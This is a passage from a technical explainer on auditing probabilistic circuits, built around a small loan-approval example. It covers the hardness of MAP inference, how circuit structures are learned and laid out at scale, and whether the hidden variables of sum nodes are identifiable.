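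The error also favours shallow branches, which Peharz and colleagues call low-depth bias. Suppose a root gives weight 0.4 to a shallow branch whose best record has probability 0.5, and weight 0.6 to a deeper branch that multiplies two sum nodes. Each sum node gives equal weight to two identical children, and each child's best value has probability 0.8. The deeper branch contributes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 to the probability of its best record. Max-product keeps only one child at each sum node, so it scores this branch at 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 and picks the shallow branch, which scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Every further sum node on a route multiplies the score by another weight below one. The method therefore favours the parts of a circuit with the least structure, where the variables are closest to independent.

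Peharz and colleagues trace the bias to hidden choices in the branches that max-product does not take. Max-product in effect gives these choices a factor of 1, while choices along the route it takes lower the product. The researchers also tried giving the choices in untaken branches a factor below 1, by treating every option as equally likely, but on average the results were slightly further from the true optimum of the original circuits.

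In the same experiments, they compared max-product with exhaustive search on small circuits with random weights. In the most favourable setting, max-product found the most probable record in 72 of 100 circuits with four binary variables, 32 with nine, and 5 with sixteen. At sixteen variables, the record it returned was typically a little under half as probable as the best one. Max-product may do better with learned weights. Still, an auditor who receives a "most likely case" from a non-deterministic circuit should ask which algorithm produced it.

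### A maximum cut inside a mixture

No algorithm can be fast on every circuit unless all NP-hard problems have fast solutions. To see why, take a graph with n vertices and a set E of edges, and divide the vertices into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. The division cuts an edge if the edge's two ends are in different groups. Finding a maximum cut, a division that cuts as many edges as possible, is NP-hard.

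We can turn this problem into a circuit with one sum node. Each edge gets two product nodes, one for each way of cutting it. The first fixes one end at 0 and the other at 1, and the second does the reverse. Both treat each of the remaining n − 2 vertices as a fair coin. Each of the 2|E| product nodes has weight 1/(2|E|).

Now take any division x. An edge that x cuts matches exactly one of its two product nodes, which outputs 1/2^(n−2), and an edge that x leaves uncut matches neither. Adding these up gives

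P(x) = cut(x) / (2|E| · 2^(n−2))

where cut(x) is the number of edges that x cuts. The most probable record is therefore a maximum cut. The circuit is smooth and decomposable, and its size is only 2|E| × (n + 1) links.

In a triangle, n and |E| are both 3, so P(x) = cut(x)/12. Two divisions put all the vertices in one group and have probability 0. The other six cut two edges each and have probability 1/6, so the probabilities sum to 1. On a square, the best division puts neighbouring corners in different groups, cuts all four edges and has probability 1/8. Max-product fixes the two ends of one edge but can put the other corners in either group, so it can return a division with half that probability.

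The worst cases for a lender are equally hard to find. Suppose half the applicants are approved, with features distributed as in the circuit above, and half are refused, with every feature set by a fair coin flip. An applicant's odds of approval are then 2·cut(x)/|E|, so the applicant most likely to be approved again corresponds to a maximum cut. An auditor can compute any given applicant's chance exactly but, for a large circuit of this kind, may still be unable to find the highest chance.

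A rough answer might be enough for an audit, and the maximum-cut circuit allows one because a random division cuts half the edges on average, but other circuits do not. In *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, Conaty, Mauá and de Campos (2017) started from the problem of finding the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, which is hard to approximate. Their circuit has one product node per vertex, which sets that vertex to 1, its neighbours to 0, and every other vertex to 0 or 1 with equal probability. With suitable weights, the probability of a record is proportional to the number of product nodes it matches, and the vertices of those nodes never share an edge.

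Even in a plain mixture of independent profiles, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of (m − 1)^ε of the best, for any ε below 1, unless P equals NP. Here m is the number of sum and product nodes. Solving each profile separately and keeping the best result guarantees a factor of m − 1, so that guarantee can hardly be improved. With a thousand profiles, it ensures only that the answer has at least a thousandth of the best probability.

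One more layer makes the guarantee much worse. Conaty and colleagues build a circuit from a logical formula so that the circuit's highest probability is slightly larger if the formula has a solution. They then multiply many copies of the circuit, each over separate variables, which raises the small ratio to a high power. For circuits of this height, they rule out any guarantee of 2^(s^ε), where s is the size of the input and ε is again below 1. Max-product does have a guarantee, a factor equal to the product of the numbers of children of all the sum nodes, which is about a million for twenty sum nodes with two children each.

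These are worst cases, and a small change to max-product helps in practice. Conaty and colleagues' version takes the best record from each child of a sum node, evaluates each on the full sum, and keeps the most probable. On the three-child example, it compares 0.4 for X=0 with 0.6 for X=1 and correctly chooses X=1. It is never worse than max-product, though its running time can grow with the square of the circuit's size. On ten circuits learned from public datasets, its records were between 1.00 and 1.62 times as probable as those from max-product. These ratios don't measure how far its records were from the true optimum.

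### The most likely failure

Auditors are more likely to ask which combination of income, employment and region is most common among applicants who default than to ask for the most probable complete record. The first question leaves dozens of other columns unspecified. This makes it a marginal MAP question, which stays hard even if the circuit is deterministic.

The proof again uses the maximum-cut circuit. We add a variable W that records which product node a case belongs to, and give each product node an input node for its own value of W. A complete record now determines its product node, so the circuit is deterministic and max-product finds the most probable complete record. But if W is unknown and we ask for the most probable division of the vertices, summing out W restores the original mixture, and we again have to find the maximum cut. Structured decomposability doesn't help, because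 these products of single-variable factors can be nested to match any vtree. In a lender's data, a branch code or a case number could play the role of W.

Mei and colleagues show that finding the most probable complete record and answering a marginal MAP question are otherwise equivalent. An upward pass fixes the known variables and sums out the unknown ones outside the question, leaving a smaller circuit over the variables in question. The most probable complete record of that circuit answers the marginal MAP question. The conversion takes linear time, but the smaller circuit may no longer be deterministic.

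*Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses the name Q-determinism for determinism that remains after the other variables are summed out, where Q is the set of variables being asked about. A circuit with this property answers the question in one pass, but only for that Q. For example, making a circuit Q-deterministic for income and region does not guarantee a one-pass answer to a later question about income and age.

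Their solver therefore starts from an ordinary smooth and decomposable circuit and adapts it to one question at a time. It keeps a lower bound on the best probability, given by the probability of any candidate record, and an upper bound, computed in one pass through the circuit. For the upper bound, each sum node adds its children's weighted maxima, unless the node is Q-deterministic, in which case it can safely take the largest.

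In the loan circuit, the upper bound starts at 0.3456 + 0.1568 = 0.5024, the sum of the most that P1 and P2 can each contribute. Max-product returns a candidate, an approved applicant from group 0 with a stable income, whose actual probability is 0.3528. Splitting on income gives upper bounds of 0.1952 for S=0 and 0.4128 for S=1. The S=0 bound is below the candidate's probability, so we can discard that half. Splitting the S=1 half on group leaves only G=0, with a bound of 0.3744, and splitting that on the decision lowers the bound to 0.3528. This equals the candidate's probability, so no record is more probable.

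The real solver works in the same way but prunes more finely. It computes a bound for every link in the circuit and deletes the links that cannot be part of a better answer. Each split can double the circuit's size, but the deletions shrink it. The upper and lower bounds must meet after at most as many splits as there are variables in question. An auditor can stop before finding the exact maximum if the upper bound is already below the level that would cause concern.

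Choi and colleagues tested the solver on circuits learned from twenty datasets, with 16 to 1,556 variables and up to 745,815 links, and allowed one hour per question. Using the better of their two rules for choosing splits, it solved 199 of 200 questions about 30 per cent of the variables, with another 30 per cent fixed and 40 per cent unknown. It solved 187 of the larger questions, which were about half the variables, with 20 per cent fixed and 30 per cent unknown. The search-based solver of Mei and colleagues solved 124 and 105 respectively, although it was faster on the easiest questions. Most of the new solver's failures were in a few datasets. On one collection of news texts, it solved only 3 of the 10 larger questions.

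So NP-hardness is a poor reason not to try. The experiments don't show how well the solver performs on typical sum-product networks, because their learning method produces deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits. The solver accepts circuits without these properties, but its upper bounds should be looser where many children overlap.

### The effect of an intervention

A lender that wants to raise approval rates among poorer applicants may ask what would happen if everyone had a stable income. The loan circuit gives an approval rate of 0.691 among applicants who already have one, but they may differ from the others in ways that gaining a stable income would not change.

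The answer depends on what causes what, and the same eight probabilities are consistent with several accounts. Suppose first that the "group" is the district where an applicant lives, and that income influences the choice of district as well as the lender's decision. If nothing else influences both income and the decision, giving everyone a stable income produces an approval rate of 0.691. Suppose instead that group comes first and affects both income and the decision. We then have to take the approval rate for stable incomes in each group and weight it by the group's share of all applicants:

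0.6 × 0.754 + 0.4 × 0.5375 = 0.667

In a third account, the sum node represents a real hidden profile, P1 or P2, that determines each applicant's chances of both a stable income and approval. In this account, income has no effect on the decision, and the approval rate stays at 0.56. Querying the circuit can't show which account is correct, because they all imply the same joint distribution.

A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, supplies the missing information. When the graph shows that a set of variables Z accounts for all the common causes of a treatment X and an outcome Y, and that X influences none of Z, the weighted average above generalises to the adjustment formula:

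Σ over z of P(z) · P(Y=1 | X=1, z)

With ten binary variables in Z, this sum has 1,024 terms, each needing a few passes through the circuit. With thirty, it has more than a billion. The usual method, moving the sum down through the circuit, fails because every term contains a division by P(X=1, z), and the reciprocal of a sum is not the sum of the reciprocals. A deterministic sum node avoids this problem because only one child is non-zero, so the reciprocal can be taken of that child alone. Combining the rules of Vergari and colleagues for reciprocals and products gives the conditions in the table's last row.

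Without those conditions, exact adjustment is NP-hard even when the graph is known. Let Z be the vertices of a graph with edge set E, and mix three kinds of case with weights a, b and c. The first has X=1 and Y=1, with a fair coin for every vertex. The second has X=1 and Y=0, with the vertices distributed as in the maximum-cut circuit. The third has X=0, with fair coins for everything else. The formula then works out to

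a + a·c · (average over all z of 1 / (a + 2b·cut(z)/|E|))

For the triangle with all three weights equal to 1/3, this is 11/21. The result depends on how many divisions cut no edges, one edge, two edges and so on. Computing it for |E| + 1 different ratios of a to b gives enough linear equations to recover these counts, and from them the size of the maximum cut. A fast exact method for adjustment would therefore also solve the maximum-cut problem. Adding a variable like W as a further effect, outside the adjustment set, makes the circuit deterministic but leaves the problem just as hard.

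An estimate is easy to get even when the exact answer is hard to compute. The auditor can draw records from the circuit, compute the exact chance of Y=1 given X=1 and each record's values of Z, and average the results. About 9,600 draws are enough to come within one percentage point of the exact answer 19 times out of 20, however many variables Z contains. A mistake in the causal graph can cause a much larger error. In the loan example, it moves the answer by up to 13 points, and the circuit fits all three accounts equally well.

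## Finding out how a large circuit got its structure

An auditor who wants to read a circuit's graph should first find out how it was built. If a program separated income from approval with a product node because the two looked independent in the records, the node is evidence about applicants. But many large circuits get their whole layout before training starts, sometimes at random, and the data affect only the numbers on the links.

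### Growing a circuit from a table of records

The best-known method for learning the graph itself is LearnSPN, which Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos published in 2013. Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2018), in *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks*, describe it as repeatedly splitting a data table whose rows are records and whose columns are variables.

1. The program tests whether the columns fall into independent groups. If they do, it adds a product node with one child per group and starts again on each group.
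2. If they don't, it clusters the rows into sets of similar records and adds a sum node with one child per cluster. Each child's weight is its cluster's share of the rows. The program then starts again on each cluster.
3. Once a piece of the table has fewer rows than a chosen minimum, the program gives each remaining column its own input node and multiplies them together.

The independence test is a G-test. It compares the observed count of each pair of values, O, with the count expected under independence, E, by computing 2·Σ O·ln(O/E). Suppose 1,000 applicants match the loan circuit's proportions exactly. Of these, 456 have both a stable income and an approval, compared with about 370 expected under independence. The test statistic is 137, and for independent variables it exceeds 3.84 only one time in 20. The other two pairs of variables score 96 and 88, so the program cannot split the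 columns and must cluster the rows.

Suppose LearnSPN forms two clusters and puts each applicant with whichever of P1 and P2 was more likely to produce them. The P1 cluster then contains the 626 applicants who have at least two of three features: membership of group 0, a stable income and an approval. Income and approval are independent within P1, but not within this cluster. If they were, about ten people in the cluster would lack both. There are none, because anyone who lacks both has at most one of the three features. The G-test gives 24, so LearnSPN splits the cluster again, making its circuit bigger than the one that produced the data, which had one sum node. With ten times as many applicants, the statistic would be ten times as large, and LearnSPN could make many more splits before reaching its minimum number of rows. The size of a learned circuit therefore depends on the amount of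 data and the program's settings as well as on the applicants.

Even so, an auditor with the training data and the settings can trace each node back to a set of rows and columns and repeat the test. The product nodes from the third step need particular care, because the program had too few rows left to test for independence and assumed it instead. A test on a small cluster can also miss a real link. If 20 records showed roughly the same link between income and approval as the 1,000 applicants, the statistic would be about 2.7, and the program would treat the two as independent. Tests on pairs of variables can also miss patterns among three. If a flag is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, every pair among the three variables is independent, although any two determine the third.

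LearnSPN never revisits a split, so an early mistake affects everything below it. In *SymCircuit*, Ju (2026) tries to avoid this by training a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to write out whole circuits as strings of symbols. The network starts by imitating LearnSPN's circuits, and training rewards circuits that fit the data. A grammar rules out any circuit that is not smooth and decomposable. On NLTCS, a survey of long-term care with 16 yes-or-no variables, the network's circuits still fit less well than LearnSPN's, although Ju reports closing 93 per cent of the gap. The circuits are small, with about three to six sum nodes each.

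The approach is more interesting for an auditor because it can produce many circuits for the same data. A split that appears in only a few of them has weak support. But Ju notes that the training settings spread the network's choices much more widely than Bayes' rule would, so the circuits disagree more than the real uncertainty warrants.

LearnSPN also discards the boundaries between its clusters after using them to set the weights, so the finished sum node mixes all its children for every applicant. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) keeps boundaries in the model. Each child of a sum node has a learned central point, and a record goes to the child whose point is nearest, so a reader can see which child handles which records. But the boundaries usually slant across several variables, like the condition "rent above half of income",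 which makes exact marginals intractable. The paper makes them tractable again by requiring the regions to group the variables the same way the product nodes do. Without that restriction, the method gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead of exact values, so an auditor should check which version produced a reported probability.

### Laying out a circuit in blocks

Large circuits usually come from a template. Robert Peharz and others introduced one in 2019, the random sum-product network, or RAT-SPN. A program splits the variables at random into two halves, splits each half again, and continues to a chosen depth. It does this several times and combines the results. Each set of variables gets a block of nodes. The sum nodes in a block all have the same children and differ only in their weights, both at the start, when the weights are random, and after training.

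This arrangement turns a layer of sum nodes into a matrix product. Suppose the loan circuit had a second sum node above P1 and P2, with weights 0.1 and 0.9. For the approved applicant from group 1 with a stable income, P1 outputs 0.144 and P2 outputs 0.042, so the layer computes

| Sum node | Weight on P1 | Weight on P2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.144 + 0.4 × 0.042 = 0.1032 |
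| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.144 + 0.9 × 0.042 = 0.0522 |

The weights form a 2 × 2 matrix W, and the layer's output is W times the vector of the children's values. With a thousand applicants, the vector becomes a matrix with a thousand columns. The order of the nodes in the block is arbitrary, because we could swap the two rows of W, and the matching links above them, without changing any probability.

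Blocks are popular because graphics processors multiply matrices very quickly. Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, found that a simpler program, which computes each sum node separately, spends most of its time repeatedly fetching the same child values. In one of their circuits, most product nodes had 256 parents. Their software, PyJuice, fetches values for a whole block of sum nodes at once. Einsum networks, from 2020, had already used dense blocks for a similar reason. The developer chooses the block size, so a block of 256 nodes does not imply that the data contain 256 kinds of anything.

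The way a template divides the variables can still reflect the domain. Poon and Domingos's image layout cuts a picture into smaller and smaller rectangles. A hidden Markov model, which can also be written as a circuit, follows the order of a sequence. At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. One matrix holds the probabilities of moving between states, and another holds the probability of each word in each state. The model assumes that the current state carries everything relevant about the earlier words.

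Hidden Chow–Liu trees, which Anji Liu and Guy Van den Broeck introduced in 2021, get their basic structure from the data. The program measures the mutual information between each pair of variables, which is how many bits, on average, knowing one saves when describing the other. It then links the variables into the tree whose links have the highest total mutual information, attaches a hidden variable to each one, and fills in dense blocks along the tree.

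For the loan circuit, the mutual information is 0.099 bits between income and approval, 0.069 between group and income, and 0.064 between group and approval. The tree keeps the two strongest links and leaves out the one between group and approval. Among applicants with a stable income, the approval gap between groups is still about 22 percentage points, but an auditor who saw only this tree might wrongly conclude that group affects approval solely through income. The trained circuit can reproduce the gap if its hidden variables have enough states, since the hidden variable for income can also carry information about group. An auditor therefore needs to query the circuit to check for a gap, because a missing link in the tree doesn't rule one out.

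Developers also choose layouts for speed alone. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) attaches circuits to language models that generate text one byte (roughly one English letter) at a time. Generating several bytes at once is faster, but predicting them independently causes errors. For example, if a model asked for a capital of South Africa gives equal probability to "Cape Town" and "Pretoria", it might produce "Cretoria". A circuit with sum nodes can keep the letters of each name together.

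Grivas and colleagues compared four layouts: fully independent bytes, a single mixture, a hidden Markov model and a binary tree. The tree worked best for windows of 16 bytes because it can generate many bytes in parallel. It divides the window in the middle, whether or not a word ends there. With these circuits, one model ran 5.15 times as fast as when it generated one byte at a time, and another 2.24 times as fast. Both ran 1.17 times as fast as they did with independent predictions. The circuit only drafts text, which the original model then checks, so the speed-up does not reduce quality. The language model computes new circuit weights for each context, so an auditor who reads the weights after one prompt learns nothing certain about the next.

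### Size and fit

The largest circuits in the PyJuice speed tests show how large a circuit with a block layout can be on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Layout | Nodes | Links | Links per node | Seconds to train on 60,000 records once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SPN | 930,000 | 132 million | 142 | 13.8 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree | 1.42 million | 633 million | 446 | 24.9 |
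| Hidden Markov model | 388,000 | 1.17 billion | about 3,000 | 39.9 |
| Poon and Domingos's image layout | 2.06 million | 2.03 billion | 985 | 203.7 |

LearnSPN's circuits are trees, so they have one fewer link than nodes. These timings don't measure how well the circuits fit any data, and larger circuits do not always fit better. In a separate PyJuice experiment on Wikipedia text, a hidden Markov model with 2,048 states had a perplexity of 147, while one with 4,096 states had a perplexity of 168. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better.

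Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, had run into the same problem. Adding parameters soon stopped helping, even though a larger circuit can represent everything a smaller one can. They blamed training, which involves inferring the hidden choices at every level at once. They instead used a neural network to supply those choices. The network converts each piece of a text or image into a list of numbers, the lists are clustered, and the cluster number becomes the value of the circuit's hidden variable. They first trained the circuit on these values, then continued with ordinary training on the original data.

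With this method, a circuit with about 25 million parameters fitted small images better than an ordinary hidden Chow–Liu tree with about 400 million. Training a circuit with 500 million parameters took 10 hours on one graphics card. An auditor of such a circuit needs to know which neural network supplied the clusters, and then whether the resulting hidden states mean anything.

*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of links instead. A dense layer connecting h hidden states to h others needs h² weights. The paper's version arranges the states in a grid as close to square as possible, mixes them within each column, and then mixes them within each row. Every state can still reach every other in two steps, but the layer needs only about 2h^(3/2) weights. The missing links come from the grid, so they are not evidence that anything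 in the domain is independent.

Their largest text model has 524,288 hidden states, far more than the other circuits described here. By their formula, it has about 0.76 billion transition weights, while a dense matrix for the same number of states would have 275 billion. The dense model they compare it with has 32,768 states but 1.07 billion transition weights, so which circuit is largest depends on whether one counts states or weights.

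The table below compares their circuits with other models. Text8 is a collection of Wikipedia text in lower-case letters and spaces, LM1B is a larger collection of news text, and ImageNet32 contains photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Scores in bits are the average number of bits it takes to encode one character or one colour value with the model. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Test | Comparison circuit | Monarch circuit | Neural models |
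|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.88, 1.80, at most 1.61, at most 1.47 |
| LM1B, perplexity | 321 | 190 | at most 138, at most 40 |
| ImageNet32, bits per colour value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 4.28, 4.09, 3.72 |

On text8, the circuit beats two older neural models and is close to two diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. It generates a sample about 200 times as fast as the only diffusion model with a reported time. It is well behind on the harder tests. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits still trail Transformers at language modelling, partly because a circuit's routes are fixed while a Transformer's depend on the input.

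Comparing image scores requires checking whether the colours lost detail in conversion. Such a conversion lowers the score of Zhang and colleagues' own circuit from 4.62 to 4.01, which would put it ahead of Glow, a neural model with a score of 4.09. They list the score of the 2022 distilled circuits among results on converted colours. The earlier comparison, which put those circuits within about 0.3 bits of Glow, therefore probably made circuits look much closer to neural models than they were.

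### Reading every weight

Liu and colleagues used PyJuice to train a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states, of a kind that researchers use to steer the output of larger language models. Longer training improved its perplexity from 9.78 to 8.81, and doubling the number of states improved it only to 8.65. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated the eight million short sequences of training text after being trained further on a set of simple sentences, so the circuit's exact answers are about GPT-2's sentences.

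We can count what a reader would have to read. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Weights | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From each state to each state | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| From each state to each token | 4,096 × 50,257 | 205,852,672 |
| Total | | 222,629,888 |

Reading the weights at one per second, day and night, takes about seven years. With eight-hour days and weekends off, it takes nearly 30. The 4,096 probabilities for the first state add a little over an hour. These times apply when every position in a sequence shares the same weights, as in many hidden Markov models. If each of 32 positions had its own weights, reading them all day and night would take about 225 years.

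The graph is a simple row of identical layers, each linking every state to every state. Almost all of what the model has learned is in the weights, so a diagram of this circuit would look the same before and after training.

### What a layout can reveal

A random layout contains no information about the domain. If a RAT-SPN puts income and approval in the same half of the first split, an auditor can separate them by changing the random seed. Dense blocks add little information, because the same links are present in every block of every circuit, whatever the domain. A hand-made layout records its designer's assumptions, such as that nearby pixels belong together, and the auditor can ask whether those assumptions suit the data.

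In the PyJuice experiments on ImageNet32, a hidden Chow–Liu tree, whose layout is derived from data, scored 4.36 bits (lower is better) with 40 million links, while the rectangle layout scored 5.20 with 405 million. The tree's better score with about a tenth of the links suggests that its connections between colour values reflect real patterns in photographs. The comparison does not show that each link matters, since a different tree might have done nearly as well.

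An auditor can test individual links by repeatedly resampling the training records and learning the layout again each time. In the loan example, with 1,000 applicants, the link between income and approval should appear almost every time. The link between group and income is stronger than the one between group and approval by only 0.005 bits, so the second will often replace the first. The tree will then connect group directly to the decision, even though the original tree seemed to show that the lender didn't consider group.

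## Deciding whether a sum node's hidden variable means anything

The loan circuit's root gives P1 a weight of 0.6, which can be read to mean that 60 per cent of applicants are of the P1 kind. The weights of every sum node in a learned circuit can be read this way, whether LearnSPN made the node from clusters of records or a developer laid it out in a block. This reading is mathematically sound with one correction, but the mathematics does not guarantee that the kinds of applicant exist.

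### A weighted average as a hidden choice

A sum node's latent variable, Z, is the unrecorded choice among its children, and the node's weights are the probabilities of that choice. A computer can quickly draw artificial applicants using these probabilities. It starts at the root, picks one child at each sum node, follows every child at each product node, and draws a value at each input node it reaches.

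The circuit can also compute the probability of each hidden choice given an applicant's data. For an approved applicant from group 1 with a stable income, P1 contributes 0.0864 of the total probability of 0.1032, so the probability that Z selects P1 is 0.0864 / 0.1032 = 0.837. If the lender had refused the same applicant, it would be 0.0216 / 0.0888 = 0.243.

Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables, alternates between computing these chances and setting each weight to the average of the corresponding chances over the records. If those two applicants were the only training data, one round would move the root's weight on P1 from 0.6 to (0.837 + 0.243) / 2 = 0.54.

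### Twin sum nodes

Poon and Domingos justified this interpretation by adding the hidden variable Z to the circuit. They multiplied each child of the sum node by an input node that is 1 when Z has that child's value and 0 otherwise. Setting all these input nodes to 1 sums out Z and restores the original circuit. Peharz and colleagues found that the argument can fail when one sum node lies below another.

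Suppose P1 divides its applicants further, with a sum node T whose weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and P2 has no such node. Call T's hidden variable the subtype. With everything else unknown, the circuit computes the probability of subtype 1 as 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 from P1 plus the full 0.4 from P2, because P2 has no input node for the subtype. The result is 0.82. For subtype 2 it is 0.58, so the two add up to 1.4 instead of 1. The root is no longer smooth, because only one of its children has the subtype in its scope. The model also lacks any distribution of subtypes among P2's applicants.

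To repair the circuit, we multiply P2 by a twin sum node, whose only children are the two input nodes for the subtype. If the twin's weights are equal, the probability of subtype 1 is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, that of subtype 2 is 0.38, and the total is 1. When the subtype is unknown, the twin outputs 1, so every probability for group, income and decision stays the same. Peharz and colleagues prove that adding twins wherever needed produces a smooth and decomposable circuit with the original distribution over the observed variables. The repaired circuit can be quadratically larger, but it is mainly used in proofs, and EM and sampling don't require building it.

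The twin's weights are arbitrary. Equal weights are a natural choice and give subtype 1 a probability of 0.62, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit any data equally well and raise it to 0.78. (The same arbitrary weights cause the low-depth bias of max-product.) An auditor can therefore report that 70 per cent of P1's applicants have subtype 1, but not that 62 per cent of all applicants do. In general, a sum node's weights are conditional probabilities, given that the hidden choices above it lead to that node.

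The repair also corrected the training method. The EM formula that Poon and Domingos suggested omitted the child's own output, so it returned the old weights unchanged. In the correct version, each record adds the following amount to the count for child k of a sum node:

w_k · C_k · D / P

Here w_k is the child's current weight, C_k is its output, D is the derivative that the sum node receives in the downward pass, and P is the root's output. The new weights are the counts, rescaled to add up to 1. At the root, D is 1, and the formula gives the 0.837 above. Peharz and colleagues tested it on 103 image datasets in 8,652 training runs of 30 rounds each. Apart from rounding errors, no round made the fit to the training data worse.

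### From hidden choices to a Bayesian network

A circuit with explicit hidden choices can be redrawn as a Bayesian network, because it has the variables and conditional probabilities that such a network needs. In the version of Peharz and colleagues, arrows run to each hidden variable from the hidden variables above it, and from each hidden variable to every observed variable in its node's scope. *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Melibari and Poupart, 2015) had already presented a simpler network, in which arrows run only from hidden variables to observed ones. The loan circuit becomes a single hidden variable with arrows to G, S and L.

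Ordinary probability tables would make such networks enormous. If an observed variable is below twenty sum nodes, each with two children, it has twenty parents and its table has more than a million rows. But many rows are the same, because once the root selects P2, for instance, the subtype under P1 makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues replace each table with an algebraic decision diagram, a flow chart that checks one variable at a time and merges identical branches. For a circuit over yes-or-no variables, the network's size is then at most proportional to the circuit's size times the number of observed variables. The conversion loses no information, since summing out the hidden variables one at a time gives back the original circuit.

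However, the two networks differ in how the hidden variables are related. With no arrows between them, the variables are independent. Peharz and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each twin the same weights as the original node, so that 70 per cent of P2's applicants would also have subtype 1. With other twin weights, the subtype depends on the value of the root's hidden variable. No data about applicants can show whether the hidden variables are independent.

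A circuit doesn't determine even the number of its hidden variables. In *Sum-Product Network Decompilation*, Butz, Oliveira and Peharz (2019) note that one can assign a hidden variable to each sum node, or a single one to all of them. Their method groups sum nodes that have the same scope and the same number of sum nodes above them on the longest path from the root. In their example, a hidden Markov model with three hidden variables becomes a circuit with five sum nodes. Converting it back with a separate variable for each sum node gives five hidden variables, whereas their method recovers the original three, though without their names.

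This works because the method assumes that someone compiled the circuit from a Bayesian network in a particular way. A circuit learned from data has no original network. Even when there is an original network, the conversion can add arrows. If B and D are independent causes of E, the recovered network has an arrow between B and D, so an auditor who looks for missing arrows will overlook their independence.

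### Three descriptions of the same applicants

All these conversions start from the sum nodes a circuit happens to have, but very different sum nodes can produce the same distribution. If we remove income from the loan circuit, P1 and P2 cover only group and decision. The probability of being in group 1 and approved is then 0.152, and the probability of being in group 1 and refused is 0.248. For group 0, these probabilities are 0.408 and 0.192. Each row of this table describes a mixture with exactly these four probabilities.

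| Mixture | Weights | P(G=1) in each component | P(L=1) in each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profiles | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Split by group | 0.40 and 0.60 | 1 and 0 | 0.38 and 0.68 |
| Split by decision | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.271 and 0.564 | 1 and 0 |

An auditor given the original profiles might conclude that the lender responds to some hidden quality and ignores group. The split by group makes it look as if the lender treats the groups differently. The split by decision sorts applicants by outcome and describes who received each one. All three give the same answer to every question about G and L, so no such question can show which account is right.

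There are infinitely many other descriptions. Let w be the weight of one component, and let ΔG and ΔL be the differences between the components in the probabilities of G=1 and L=1. The covariance of G and L has to satisfy

w(1 − w) · ΔG · ΔL = −0.072

The averages of G and L must also be 0.40 and 0.56, which makes three equations for five unknowns. For example, two equally weighted components work if their probabilities of G=1 are 0.1 and 0.7 and their probabilities of approval are 0.80 and 0.32. In this version, an approved applicant from group 1 has a 26 per cent chance of belonging to the component where most people are approved, compared with 63 per cent in the original. More records of group and decision would not help us choose between the versions, since both fit them equally well.

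Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) calls it futile to interpret parameters or hidden variables in a model without this property. The splits by group and by decision are partial exceptions. Their sum nodes are deterministic, so each hidden variable is a copy of a recorded column and the auditor can name it with confidence. But the split by group is not evidence that the lender looked at group, because the split by decision fits equally well.

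### What a third variable settles

Putting income back removes the ambiguity, as long as we allow only two components. Each pair of variables now has its own version of the covariance equation. The covariance is −0.072 for group and income, −0.072 for group and decision, and 0.0864 for income and decision. There is also a three-way counterpart, the average product of the three variables' deviations from their means:

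w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) · ΔG · ΔS · ΔL = 0.00864

If we square this and divide by the product of the three covariances, the differences cancel:

(1 − 2w)² / (w(1 − w)) = 1/6

The solutions are w = 0.6 and w = 0.4, which give the same circuit with P1 and P2 swapped. Once w is known, the other equations determine every remaining number. P1 and P2 are therefore the only pair of profiles, each with independent variables, that produces these eight probabilities.

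*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses a theorem of Joseph Kruskal to give a general condition under which the parameters can be recovered from the distribution. The condition uses three variables, each with a matrix whose r rows are the variable's distributions in the r components. A matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. If the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the distribution determines all the parameters, up to the order of the components.

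With two components, the ranks must add up to 6. In the loan circuit, each variable's probability differs between P1 and P2, so all three ranks are 2 and the condition holds. If stable incomes were equally common in both profiles, the rank for income would be 1, the total would be 5, and group and decision could again be described in infinitely many ways. Even a very small difference in how common stable incomes are would satisfy the theorem, but the auditor would struggle to tell it from noise in a finite sample.

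With more than three variables, one can group them into three bundles and apply the same theorem. If the variables are yes-or-no, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 of them suffice for r components, where the brackets mean rounding up. So three variables are enough for two components, nine for 16, and 25 for 4,096. The guarantee is generic, meaning that it can fail only on a set of parameters with zero volume. It fails, for example, when two components are identical, because weight can move between them without changing the distribution.

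Counting equations can't safely replace the theorem. Allman and colleagues cite Leo Goodman's example of a model with three components and four yes-or-no variables. The model has 14 free numbers and its probability table has 15, yet infinitely many settings of the model give the same table.

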